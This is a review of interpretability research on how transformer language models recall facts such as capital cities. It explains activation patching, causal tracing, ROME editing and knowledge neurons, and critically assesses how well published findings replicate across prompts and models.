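# Locating factual-recall circuits in language models, and whether the findings replicate

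## What does it mean to locate the circuit behind a recalled fact?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of the computations inside it. One of its standard problems is factual recall. A language model given the words "The capital of France is" will usually continue with "Paris". The answer isn't in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from what it learned in training. Researchers want to know which internal parts recall the fact, and they look for them mostly by interfering with the model while it runs. The word "located" covers several claims that need quite different evidence, so the value of a finding depends on which claim the researcher is making.

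### From a prompt to a score for "Paris"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The capital of France is" typically comes to five of them. For each token the model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers), and from then on it keeps a running vector at each of the five positions. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Leaving aside some details such as normalisation, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update that one layer makes at one position as a plain sum:

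*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. At the position of "is", for example, a head computes a weight for that position and each one before it, then adds in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Each layer has many heads that run in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the feed-forward part of the layer, and it transforms the vector at each position without access to the others.

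After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, "is", by a learned matrix called the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another function converts the logits into probabilities. The model predicts the next token from this vector alone, so some attention head has to move information to it from "France", one position earlier. That information may be about France, or it may already be about Paris. Studies of recall largely try to find where in this process the model gets from France to Paris.

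Researchers need a metric to follow this process. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer, here Paris minus Rome. A component that favours city names in general raises both scores, so its effect cancels out. The logit difference also suits the additive structure of the residual stream, since a component that adds 2 to the Paris score does so regardless of what other components add. But the same 2 points could raise the probability of "Paris" by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

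### Circuits and patching

Researchers looking for a circuit first have to decide what counts as a part. A common choice is to treat every attention head and every MLP as a node, with an edge from each node to any later node that can read what it added to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. A circuit is a small set of these nodes, with the edges between them, that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Some researchers use smaller parts. They give a component a separate node at each token position, or work with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions.

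Researchers choose the nodes mainly by activation patching, which means replacing an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run to see how the output changes. The example below uses the France prompt and a second prompt that differs only in the country, with hypothetical scores.

| Run | Prompt | Intervention | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The capital of France is | none | 5.0 |
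| Corrupted | The capital of Italy is | none | −4.0 |
| Patched | The capital of Italy is | one component's output comes from the France run | 2.3 |

The two unpatched runs lie 9.0 points apart, and the patch covers 6.3 of them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express this as a share:

*(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.3 + 4.0) / 9.0 = 0.70*

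A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the full preference for Paris. At 0.70 the model prefers Paris to Rome, even though the prompt was about Italy. The researcher repeats this for each head, each MLP and perhaps each position to map where patching has an effect.

The value copied from the France run already reflects everything that earlier layers did with the word "France", so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the component holds 70% of the fact. Two components in sequence can each score 0.70 because the later one passes on what the earlier one contributed, so the scores need not add up to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out a possible false positive. The Paris-minus-Rome score rises if the Paris logit rises or the Rome logit falls, and a patch that simply damages the model will tend to lower the logit of whichever answer was on top. Looking at the two logits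 separately catches this.

The choice of the second prompt matters just as much, because it determines which components patching can find. The France and Italy prompts differ only in the country, so comparing them identifies components whose output depends on the country and misses those that respond to "capital" or to the sentence being in English. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence about the Louvre finds the components that process the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation finds those that process the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds those that select which attribute to recall. A patching result always describes a difference between two sets of prompts, so a report of a "France circuit" is incomplete unless it names the comparison.

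In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another input. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and an average can be a value that the component never takes. For example, if the component's outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their average is the centre, where none of the outputs lie. Many researchers therefore prefer the value from another input. In the running example, this means patching in reverse, by putting a component's output from the Italy run into the France run.

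### Readable, needed, enough

In the weakest sense, a fact is "located" when a researcher can read the answer off at some point in the model. The simplest technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. If "Paris" is the top prediction at layer 20, the vector at that layer carries information that points to Paris. Rai and colleagues stress that this evidence is only correlational, because it doesn't show that later layers use that information. Failing to find "Paris" at an early layer is also poor evidence that the information is absent. In the open model BLOOM, more than half of the earlier layers often return the input token under the logit lens, probably because those layers encode information in a form that the unembedding matrix does not fit.

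A stronger claim is that the component is necessary for the model's answer. The test is to ablate it on the France prompt, or overwrite it with its value from the Italy run, and see whether the 5.0 collapses. A different claim is that the component is sufficient. The worked example tests this by running the model on the Italy prompt and replacing one value with its counterpart from the France run, which flips the answer to Paris. The component is sufficient only in a relative sense, because the result also depends on the later machinery working normally and on the prompt having already asked for a capital.

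Removing a component and restoring it often give different results about whether it matters. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two toy circuits. In the first, the output depends on A and B together, so removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one achieves nothing. In the second, either A or B is enough, so restoring one brings the answer back, but removing one has no effect because the other still produces the answer. Both arrangements occur in real models. The second resembles backup heads, which are attention heads that compensate when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 measurement by McGrath and colleagues, who found that such backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so an ablation would show only about 30% of what the original component was doing.

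A patch can leave the output unchanged even when the patched component holds the relevant information. This happens in the A-and-B case, where patching one component has an effect only if the other is patched too. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-expert audiences, describes an unchanged output as a sign that the information sits elsewhere. That is a reasonable first guess, but it is wrong in this case.

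Experiments on factual recall show that a step can be necessary but often not sufficient for the right answer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each prompt, they found the layer after which the model needed no further processing at the subject's position to answer correctly. When they replaced the subject's vector with a different subject's from that layer on, the models lost the right answer in more than 99% of cases on the main processing route, which shows that the models needed the original vector. The researchers then supplied the finished vector to all later layers while the earlier layers held the wrong subject's values. This gave the right answer in about 56% of cases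 for Llama and 44% for Qwen. In the remaining cases, the later computation evidently also drew on something from the earlier layers. A paper that reported only the first experiment could correctly claim to have located a necessary step, but readers could easily mistake that step for the whole mechanism.

A claim about a circuit is usually a claim that a whole set of components is enough. The standard measure is faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when everything outside it is ablated. For Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, this property is what justifies studying the circuit in place of the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compute it in the same way as the share above:

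*(circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)*

In the same example, suppose the full model scores 5.0 on the France prompt and −4.0 when every component takes its value from the Italy prompt, a difference of 9.0. If only the circuit keeps its France values and the score is 4.1, that is 8.1 above the lower score, so faithfulness is 8.1 / 9.0 = 0.90.

Some researchers want a circuit to contain only the components that help the model answer correctly, while others want every component that affects the answer, including those that push against it. Mueller and colleagues complain that the field uses one word for both aims. A circuit that leaves out the components working against "Paris" can have a faithfulness score above 1, higher than the full model's, which looks excellent for the first aim but is an error for the second. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics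 are not Robust* (2024) shows that the score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. And since the full model trivially scores 1, a faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit. Rai and colleagues therefore list two companion criteria, minimality, which means that the circuit contains nothing it could do without, and completeness, which means that it includes all the components the model uses.

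### Where a fact is stored and where the model retrieves it

Everything so far concerns activations, the values a model computes while processing a prompt, which are discarded when the run ends. If the model "knows" that Paris is the capital of France while it is processing a recipe, that knowledge must be in its weights, the numbers set during training.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised picture of how a stored association relates to its retrieval. Inside an MLP, a direction in the residual stream that represents a subject acts as a trigger. The stronger its activation, the more the MLP adds of a stored pattern that the weights tie to it. In his example, "Michael Jordan" triggers "plays basketball"; in the running example, "France" would trigger "capital: Paris". The association is a lasting disposition of the weights, and retrieval happens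 when a prompt activates it. Beckmann cautions that the same matrix multiplication can also be read as combining many inputs without looking anything up, and that the arithmetic alone is not enough to choose between the two readings.

Activation patching intervenes on the retrieval of a fact. A share of 0.70 at some MLP is consistent with that MLP's weights storing the fact, but also with other explanations. Hochman and colleagues allow that a layer on the route may extract part of the answer from the weights, prepare the subject's vector so that a later layer can do so, or convert an already extracted answer into a form the rest of the model can use. They also note that "retrieval" has no agreed definition. It could mean a gradual build-up over many layers, or the single point at which the vector contains enough information to yield the answer. Two studies that use different definitions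 can therefore identify different layers without contradicting each other.

### Repeating a result

The terms for repeated studies are, if anything, even less consistent. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that scientific fields use them in contradictory ways. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, swapped its own definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records.

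The National Academies define reproduction as getting the same result from the same data and code. For example, a second person runs the original scripts on the original prompts and again finds 0.70 at the same component. Replication means getting a consistent result from a separate study of the same question with new data. Another group might draw up its own list of countries and write its own patching code for the same model. New code or a new team would not be enough without the new list. Generalisation means that the result also holds for prompts, facts or models that were not studied. A result found with "The capital of France is" might or might not hold for "France's seat of government is", the capital of Mongolia, the currency of France, or the same prompt in a different model.

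The border between replication and generalisation is partly a matter of judgement. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) count tests on new data instances, new models and related tasks as generalisation, whereas the National Academies would treat a study with new data on the same question as a replication. A patching experiment cannot settle generalisation by itself, because it supports no conclusion about prompts outside the distribution the researcher chose.

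These distinctions determine how useful a circuit is for safety work. If a developer disables the circuit for a piece of dangerous knowledge, an auditor may have to certify that the model can no longer give it out. The auditor then needs the result to hold when the experiment is rerun, when a second study uses its own data and, above all, when the question is rephrased. If circuits do not carry over between models, the auditor also has to start again with each new release.

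## What happens inside a model when it names a capital city?

Most work on factual recall starts from a three-stage account that researchers developed in 2022 and 2023, using models that were small even then. According to this account, when a model processes "The capital of France is", MLPs in the early and middle layers add information about France, such as its language, continent and capital, to the residual stream at the position of "France". If the subject's name takes several tokens, this happens at the last one. Attention heads also move information about the relation, "the capital of", to the final position, "is". In later layers, heads at the final position extract the requested attribute from the enriched "France" vector, which raises the score for "Paris".

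This is the enrichment-and-extraction account. Its stages rest on different experiments, and some have much better support than others.

### The subject's last token

The evidence for the first stage began with causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run uses the same prompt with random noise added to the subject. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts that the model already completed correctly. The method has three steps:

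1. Run the model normally and store every internal vector. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
2. Run it again with noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and the probability fell to 8.47%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one stored vector back at one position and layer, and let the model compute the rest from there. The rise in probability is that vector's indirect effect.

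Restoring vectors at the final position in the last layers brought the answer back, which was no surprise, since the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was a second site, at the subject's last token around layer 15. Restoring a single vector there recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. (The paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% for this site, which would be a gain of only about 6.5 points.)

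That vector contains everything the earlier layers added, so Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring the output of any single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so they had to restore about ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, a run of MLPs then recovered up to 6.6 points, and a run of attention layers only 1.6. The common claim that middle-layer MLPs recall facts therefore applies to runs of layers that span a fifth of the network.

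A further test supports this explanation. The researchers restored the subject's vector but held the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers had little effect, but restoring it in higher layers still worked, apparently because the MLPs had already made their contribution by that point. Freezing the attention layers in the same way produced no such change.

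Some facts don't fit these averages. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and for the maker of Windows Media Player, it was "Windows". The results also depend on how much noise the researcher adds.

### From "France" to "is"

Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking attention from the final position to the subject at different layers can show when the final position depends on information from the subject. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using a method called attention knockout. An attention head turns raw scores into weights, and setting a raw score to minus infinity makes its weight zero. They blocked attention this way in every head across a band of neighbouring layers, so that the final position received nothing directly from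 the subject's tokens in those layers, and then moved the band through the network. The band was nine layers wide in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For each model they used about 1,200 correctly completed prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements built by Meng and colleagues.

Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. So the relation seems to reach the final position before the subject does. The order was the same whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first.

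Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's vector contains by the time it is used at the final position. They applied the logit lens at the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured the share that also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's initial token vectors. They then zeroed the updates from ten consecutive MLPs or attention layers at a time, and concluded that the early MLPs were the main source of the increase.

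The attributes rate is a loose measure. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A high rate shows that the vector has moved towards words associated with the subject, but not that it holds a set of facts about the subject.

The case for broad enrichment also depends on word order. In "France has the capital city", the model processes "France" before the relation, so what the MLPs add at "France" can't depend on which fact the prompt asks for. Unless they add many attributes, the right one may be missing. The case is weaker for the standard capital-city prompt, "The capital of France is", because the relation comes first and the vector at "France" may already reflect it.

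Geva and colleagues observed the last stage, extraction by attention heads in the upper layers, in about 70% of predictions. Many of these heads encoded subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, which complicates the view that MLPs store the facts and attention only moves them.

### Several contributions to one answer

In the account so far, the relation selects the right attribute from the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Their main tool was direct logit attribution. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score for "Paris" is one too, apart from a normalisation step:

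*score for Paris = sum over all components of (component's output at the final position · unembedding vector for Paris)*

The dot is the inner product, and each term is one component's direct contribution. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so the researchers could also split each head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

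The researchers called an attention head a subject head if, on average, the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much to its effect on the answer's score as the relation's tokens did. These heads raise the scores of the subject's attributes, often regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head raised the score of "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and raise the scores of many answers of the right type. On prompts with "has the capital city", they raised the scores of many cities by amounts that hardly changed with the country. Mixed heads do some of both. The MLPs at the final position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

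None of these contributions has to identify the answer by itself, as an example with hypothetical scores shows:

| Component | Paris | Rome | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head reading "France" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Relation head reading "capital" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Each head alone leaves Paris tied with another answer, but their combined contributions give Paris the highest score. The relation head adds equally to the scores for Paris and Rome, so it cancels out of the difference between them, and a study that relied on this metric would leave the head out of the circuit. Chughtai and colleagues consider such narrower studies legitimate if the researchers say which part of the behaviour they leave unexplained.

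Direct logit attribution can show how the contributions at the final position add up, but it can't test the first stage of the standard account. An MLP that enriches the vector at "France" adds nothing at the final position, so it makes no direct contribution to the score.

In their additive account, Chughtai and colleagues agree with Geva and colleagues about the route that information takes, but disagree about how the model selects one attribute. Geva and colleagues argue that the final position uses the relation to query the subject's vector, whereas Chughtai and colleagues argue that several heads contribute candidates and the right answer is the one on which they overlap. The difference is partly one of degree, because the relation does affect how strongly some subject heads attend to the subject. The evidence for the additive account comes mostly from one model and a small handwritten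 dataset, in which an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens.

### Fifteen capitals in GPT-2 small

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) looked specifically at capitals. They combined 15 country-capital pairs with 15 templates to make 225 prompts. The templates all contain "the capital of X is" and differ only in their openings, such as "As we all know" or "Don't forget".

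GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. At the final position, the logit lens first shows the country's name at layer 9, and the capital ranks above it at layer 10. The model seems to bring "France" to the final position and then turn it into "Paris".

Lv and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by replacing each head's output at the final position with its average over all prompts and measuring the direct effect on the capital's score. Two heads stood out, L9H8 (head 8 in layer 9) and L10H0. Both attend mostly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more their output points towards the country's name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. L9H8 also partly converts the country to its capital. When the researchers passed a country's vector through this head's weights, the correct capital appeared among the top five tokens, and for some countries this worked even with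 the raw token vector from before the first layer. On a second task, naming the developer of a product such as the iPhone, L9H8 was inactive but L10H0 still contributed.

Their claims about the MLPs are harder to assess. They approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of the outputs of the heads in its layer, plus the incoming residual stream and a constant vector. In layer 9, head L9H8 received a weight of 0.08, the largest of only three positive weights, and they concluded that the MLP amplifies this head. But a weight of 0.08 adds only about 8% to the head's contribution. The MLP also partly cancels most of the other heads, which have negative weights, and this probably matters more.

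Lv and colleagues credit the MLP in layer 10 with the step from country to capital. Its output is almost perpendicular to the directions of both names, so neither name shows up in it under the logit lens. They therefore projected the constant vector onto the plane spanned by the two directions. The projection had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from country to capital, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.361 for the full MLP output.

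However, the equation uses the same constant vector for every prompt. That vector can shift the prediction from country names to capital names, but it can't favour Paris when the prompt is about France and Tokyo when it is about Japan. On this reading, the result fits the additive account well, since Chughtai and colleagues also found that MLPs at the final position favour a whole class of answers. The information that picks out Paris must then come from elsewhere, and L9H8 is an obvious candidate.

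The last layer lowers the probability of the correct capital. Most of its heads attend to the first token and add common words such as "and", while its MLP pushes the prediction towards an average token. When Lv and colleagues cancelled both effects in GPT-2 small, the capital's probability rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. The unmodified model gives the right capital little probability and tends to continue with a generic word such as "not".

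The two heads remained important when the researchers changed the wording to "X's capital is", although the country's probability at layer 9 fell from as much as 50% to 5%. They found a similar sequence in larger GPT-2 models and in Llama-2-7B, involving different heads and layers. The explanation of the MLPs' role did not hold in Meta's OPT-1.3B. On a prompt about England, the layer-20 MLP mainly shifted the prediction from "England" towards "not", and hardly at all towards "London".

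### When the prompt names the wrong capital

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) covers many more capitals, but with a different task. Its prompts state a false capital, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. The study used 62,992 such prompts, made from 248 country-capital pairs. The model can give the memorised answer, Warsaw, or repeat the stated one, London. Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised answer 43% of the time and the stated one 26%. When it gave neither, it mostly repeated the name of the country. Memorised answers were more common in larger models and for countries that appear often in the training data.

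To find the heads behind this choice, Yu and colleagues used direct logit attribution on 200 of the prompts, with the score for the memorised city minus the score for the stated one as the measure. They then multiplied the output of promising heads by various factors and kept the heads with the strongest effect. The best result came from L15H7, which they call a memory head. With a negative factor on this one head out of 384, the model gave the stated answer on 86.2% of all the prompts and the memorised one on only 4%. (The abstract puts the first figure at 88%.)

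That is a large effect for a single head, but a negative factor reverses the head's output instead of removing it, so the effect may be far larger than the head's normal contribution to the memorised answer. Strengthening the head raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Reversing its output also changed the form of the answers. The number that began "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of answers in this form gave the city stated in the prompt. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model copying a sentence from the prompt, a hypothesis that Yu and colleagues suggest testing.

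It is also unclear how special this head is. Using another sample of prompts, the researchers identified L11H11, which had a similar effect, but they left it out of the main paper because they found it harder to interpret. The corresponding head for stated answers is L19H14 in the main results, L19H12 in the appendix's list of heads and L19H4 in the analysis of weights. At least one of these labels is presumably a misprint, and anyone trying to repeat the work would have to guess which.

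Yu and colleagues decoded the weights of L15H7 into tokens, many of which were geographical. When they used the same factors on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer memorised and stated answers and more invalid ones. The head therefore seems to specialise in geography rather than act as a general switch between memory and context. Like L9H8 in GPT-2 small, it sits past the middle of its network and has geographical associations in its own weights, as one would expect from the extraction heads that Geva and colleagues describe.

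### What newer models have kept

The importance of the subject's position has held up best. Hochman and colleagues found the subject's vector necessary in two newer models too, although they also found redundant routes. The role of the early MLPs is less certain. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models with 100 facts. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs at the subject's last token again had large effects. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers had a larger effect than early MLPs. Meng and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where early attention mattered more than in GPT-2.

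The paper's main text describes two such exceptions, a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. But the DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, so the two aren't independent cases.

The tests also gave conflicting results. Restoring early attention outputs in the Qwen-based models brought back much of the answer, yet severing those layers barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing had failed to suppress attention properly, and ran a third test, zeroing the outputs of five consecutive layers. They say the result supports the importance of early attention. They may be right, but early attention could also have a backup, which would make it sufficient but not necessary.

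*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, October 2025) examined whether recall has components of its own by comparing 30 recall prompts with 30 reasoning prompts. A typical recall prompt asks for the capital of France. A matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The study also used puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which the model has to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from examples.

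Researchers looked for layers, heads and neurons that behave differently on recall and reasoning prompts, and then disabled them. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15% and left reasoning almost unchanged. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling an equally large random selection of components lowered accuracy by about 2% on either task. This random control is a strength of the study, and many studies of recall lack one.

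But with 30 prompts per task, a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five questions. The prompts also differ in more than the need to reason. Only the continent question contains its own answer, "Europe", so the comparison may partly be between copying from the prompt and recalling from memory. If so, it isn't very surprising that 74% of all attention heads showed a preference for one type of prompt.

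Fartale and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers support recall and deeper ones support reasoning. But the layers their cross-validation consistently assigned to reasoning were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28, and those for recall ranged from 3 to 25. They also claim in the abstract that the pattern holds across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the experiments in the paper use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The difference between the effects of the two interventions merits follow-up, but the paper offers little evidence that recall and reasoning are divided by depth.

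### How few facts this rests on

| Study | Models in the main experiments | Facts or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 1,000 facts the model knew |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | about 1,200 known facts per model |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Pythia-2.8b | a small handwritten set |
| Lv and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 15 capitals in 15 templates |
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4b | 248 capitals in 62,992 prompts |
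| Choe and colleagues | 17 models, four of them in the main text | 100 known facts |
| Fartale and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30 recall and 30 reasoning prompts |

The 225 prompts in GPT-2 small contain only 15 facts, so the number of prompts can overstate the evidence. Repeating a fact with another lead-in, such as "Bear in mind", adds little evidence about whether a head handles capitals in general. All 15 countries are well known, from China to Thailand. Yu and colleagues found that a country's frequency in the training data affects whether the model gives the memorised capital, so results for France may not hold for Guinea-Bissau. Their dataset includes rare countries, but it tests whether the model relies on memory when the prompt contains a false statement, which is not quite the same as plain recall.

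Several of these studies also kept only facts that the model got right. This is reasonable for studying how recall works, but it leaves open what happens when recall fails. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the MLPs may never have added Canberra to the subject's vector, or they may have added it and the later heads extracted the wrong city. The standard account allows for both, and averages over correct answers don't show which one happened.

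## Is a fact stored in one place?

In the enrichment-and-extraction account, MLPs add "capital: Paris" to the vector for France. This suggests that the fact is stored in particular MLP weights, where a researcher could find, change or delete it. The early evidence for this claim was good, but there are also objections to it.

### The case for an address in the weights

An MLP consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Researchers call its hidden units neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

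*MLP output = sum over neurons of (neuron's activation × neuron's output vector)*

A neuron's activation depends on how closely the incoming vector matches the neuron's pattern in the first matrix of the feed-forward layer. Its output vector comes from the second matrix and is the same for every prompt. In a 2021 paper, Geva and co-authors proposed treating the pattern as a key and the output vector as a value, so that the layer acts as a key-value memory. A neuron whose key matches France and whose value makes the model more likely to output "Paris" would then hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

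Dai and colleagues (2022) went further and claimed that two to five "knowledge neurons" hold a single fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, describe the search. The researcher gradually raises one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds. Neurons that score highly on many prompts for the same fact are the candidates. When Dai and colleagues set these neurons to zero, the right answer became less likely, while other tokens hardly changed.

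Editing gave the idea its most practical support. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing together with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites a fact by changing the second matrix of one MLP. In simplified form, let *k* be the list of neuron activations for "France" and *u* the change in output that would turn the answer into "Rome":

*new matrix = old matrix + u kᵀ / (k · k)*

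Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives the old output plus *u*. Activations perpendicular to *k* give the same output as before. ROME also uses statistics about other subjects to limit side effects. In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on averaged tracing results, and edits there work almost perfectly.

There was a theory of how an MLP could store a fact, a tracing method that pointed to certain layers, and an edit at those layers that changed the model's answer.

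### Edits work almost everywhere

What this argument lacked was a comparison with edits at other layers, fact by fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, supplied one for 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability causal tracing restored, using windows of five MLPs. They then edited the fact at that layer and computed a rewrite score:

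*(probability of the new answer after the edit − before) / (1 − probability before)*

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

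ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Because nearly every edit succeeded, there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures in the last layer. Still, tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and edits in layers 4 to 9 changed them too, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer.

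One possible reason is that an edit can add a push towards "Rome" strong enough to outweigh an intact contribution towards "Paris" from elsewhere. Another, suggested by Hochman and colleagues, is that if recall needs several transformations of the subject's vector, an edit may succeed by interfering with any one of them, wherever the fact is stored. They ran no edits to test this, and their explanation doesn't easily account for why edits also work in very late layers.

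Hase and colleagues also tested a variant of editing that is closer to causal tracing. In this variant, which they call Fact Forcing, the edit must restore the correct answer when the subject is noised. Tracing results were then related to edit success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using them to choose the layer. Hase and colleagues continue to regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to study where information is during processing, and dispute only that it shows which weights to change.

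### Neurons for grammar

Niu and colleagues tested knowledge neurons by applying the search used to find them to grammar. Their main example uses BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills gaps in sentences, and 1,000 sentence pairs that contrast phrases such as "those horses" and "that horses". They found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those", so grammatical number looked just as localised as a fact.

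This doesn't refute knowledge neurons, because a model could store facts and grammar in the same way. But if the search also returns a couple of neurons for a rule of grammar, its success with facts is weak evidence about facts in particular. The number of neurons is small partly because of the procedure. In the version that Niu and colleagues used, the researcher adjusts a threshold until between two and five neurons remain. Suppressing the neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer the model chose.

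Niu and colleagues ran two further tests of ROME. The first was whether a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada would also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. The second was whether a model edited with a new fact about toothache would also apply it to "tooth pain". ROME failed both. Yao and colleagues had already found in 2023 that edits carried over to about 90% of simple paraphrases but only about 50% of questions about a consequence of the new fact, such as which city a person's new university is in. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of "token expression", which fall short of knowledge.

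The symmetry test is demanding, though, because "Canada → Ottawa" and "Ottawa → Canada" could be two separate entries, each with its own location. Failing the test shows that ROME doesn't change a fact in the everyday sense of the word, but the association it does change could still be stored in one place.

### An attempt to read the lookup table

If MLPs are lookup tables, researchers should be able to explain how one works, neuron by neuron. A Google DeepMind team tried to do this in 2023 by studying how Pythia-2.8b recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the answer was baseball, basketball or American football.

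The team first simplified the circuit. The first two attention layers move the first name to the surname's position. MLPs in layers 2 to 6 process the combined name, after which a linear classifier can read off the sport. The team could ablate later attention layers at this stage, along with the layer 1 MLP, and lose little performance. This fits the first stage of the standard account well.

They then tried to explain what the neurons in those five MLPs do. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a full name, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan", and write the sport directly. But the neurons that wrote the sport already received a signal that depended on the combination of names, so earlier neurons must have done part of the detection.

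Another hypothesis was that the first few MLPs turn each athlete's name into an arbitrary code, much as a hash function does, and later MLPs look up the code. An arbitrary code contains no information about the athlete's sport, so a classifier applied to those early layers should do no better than chance on athletes it hadn't seen. Instead, its accuracy rose steadily through those layers, which ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis. The team could neither confirm nor rule out a looser version.

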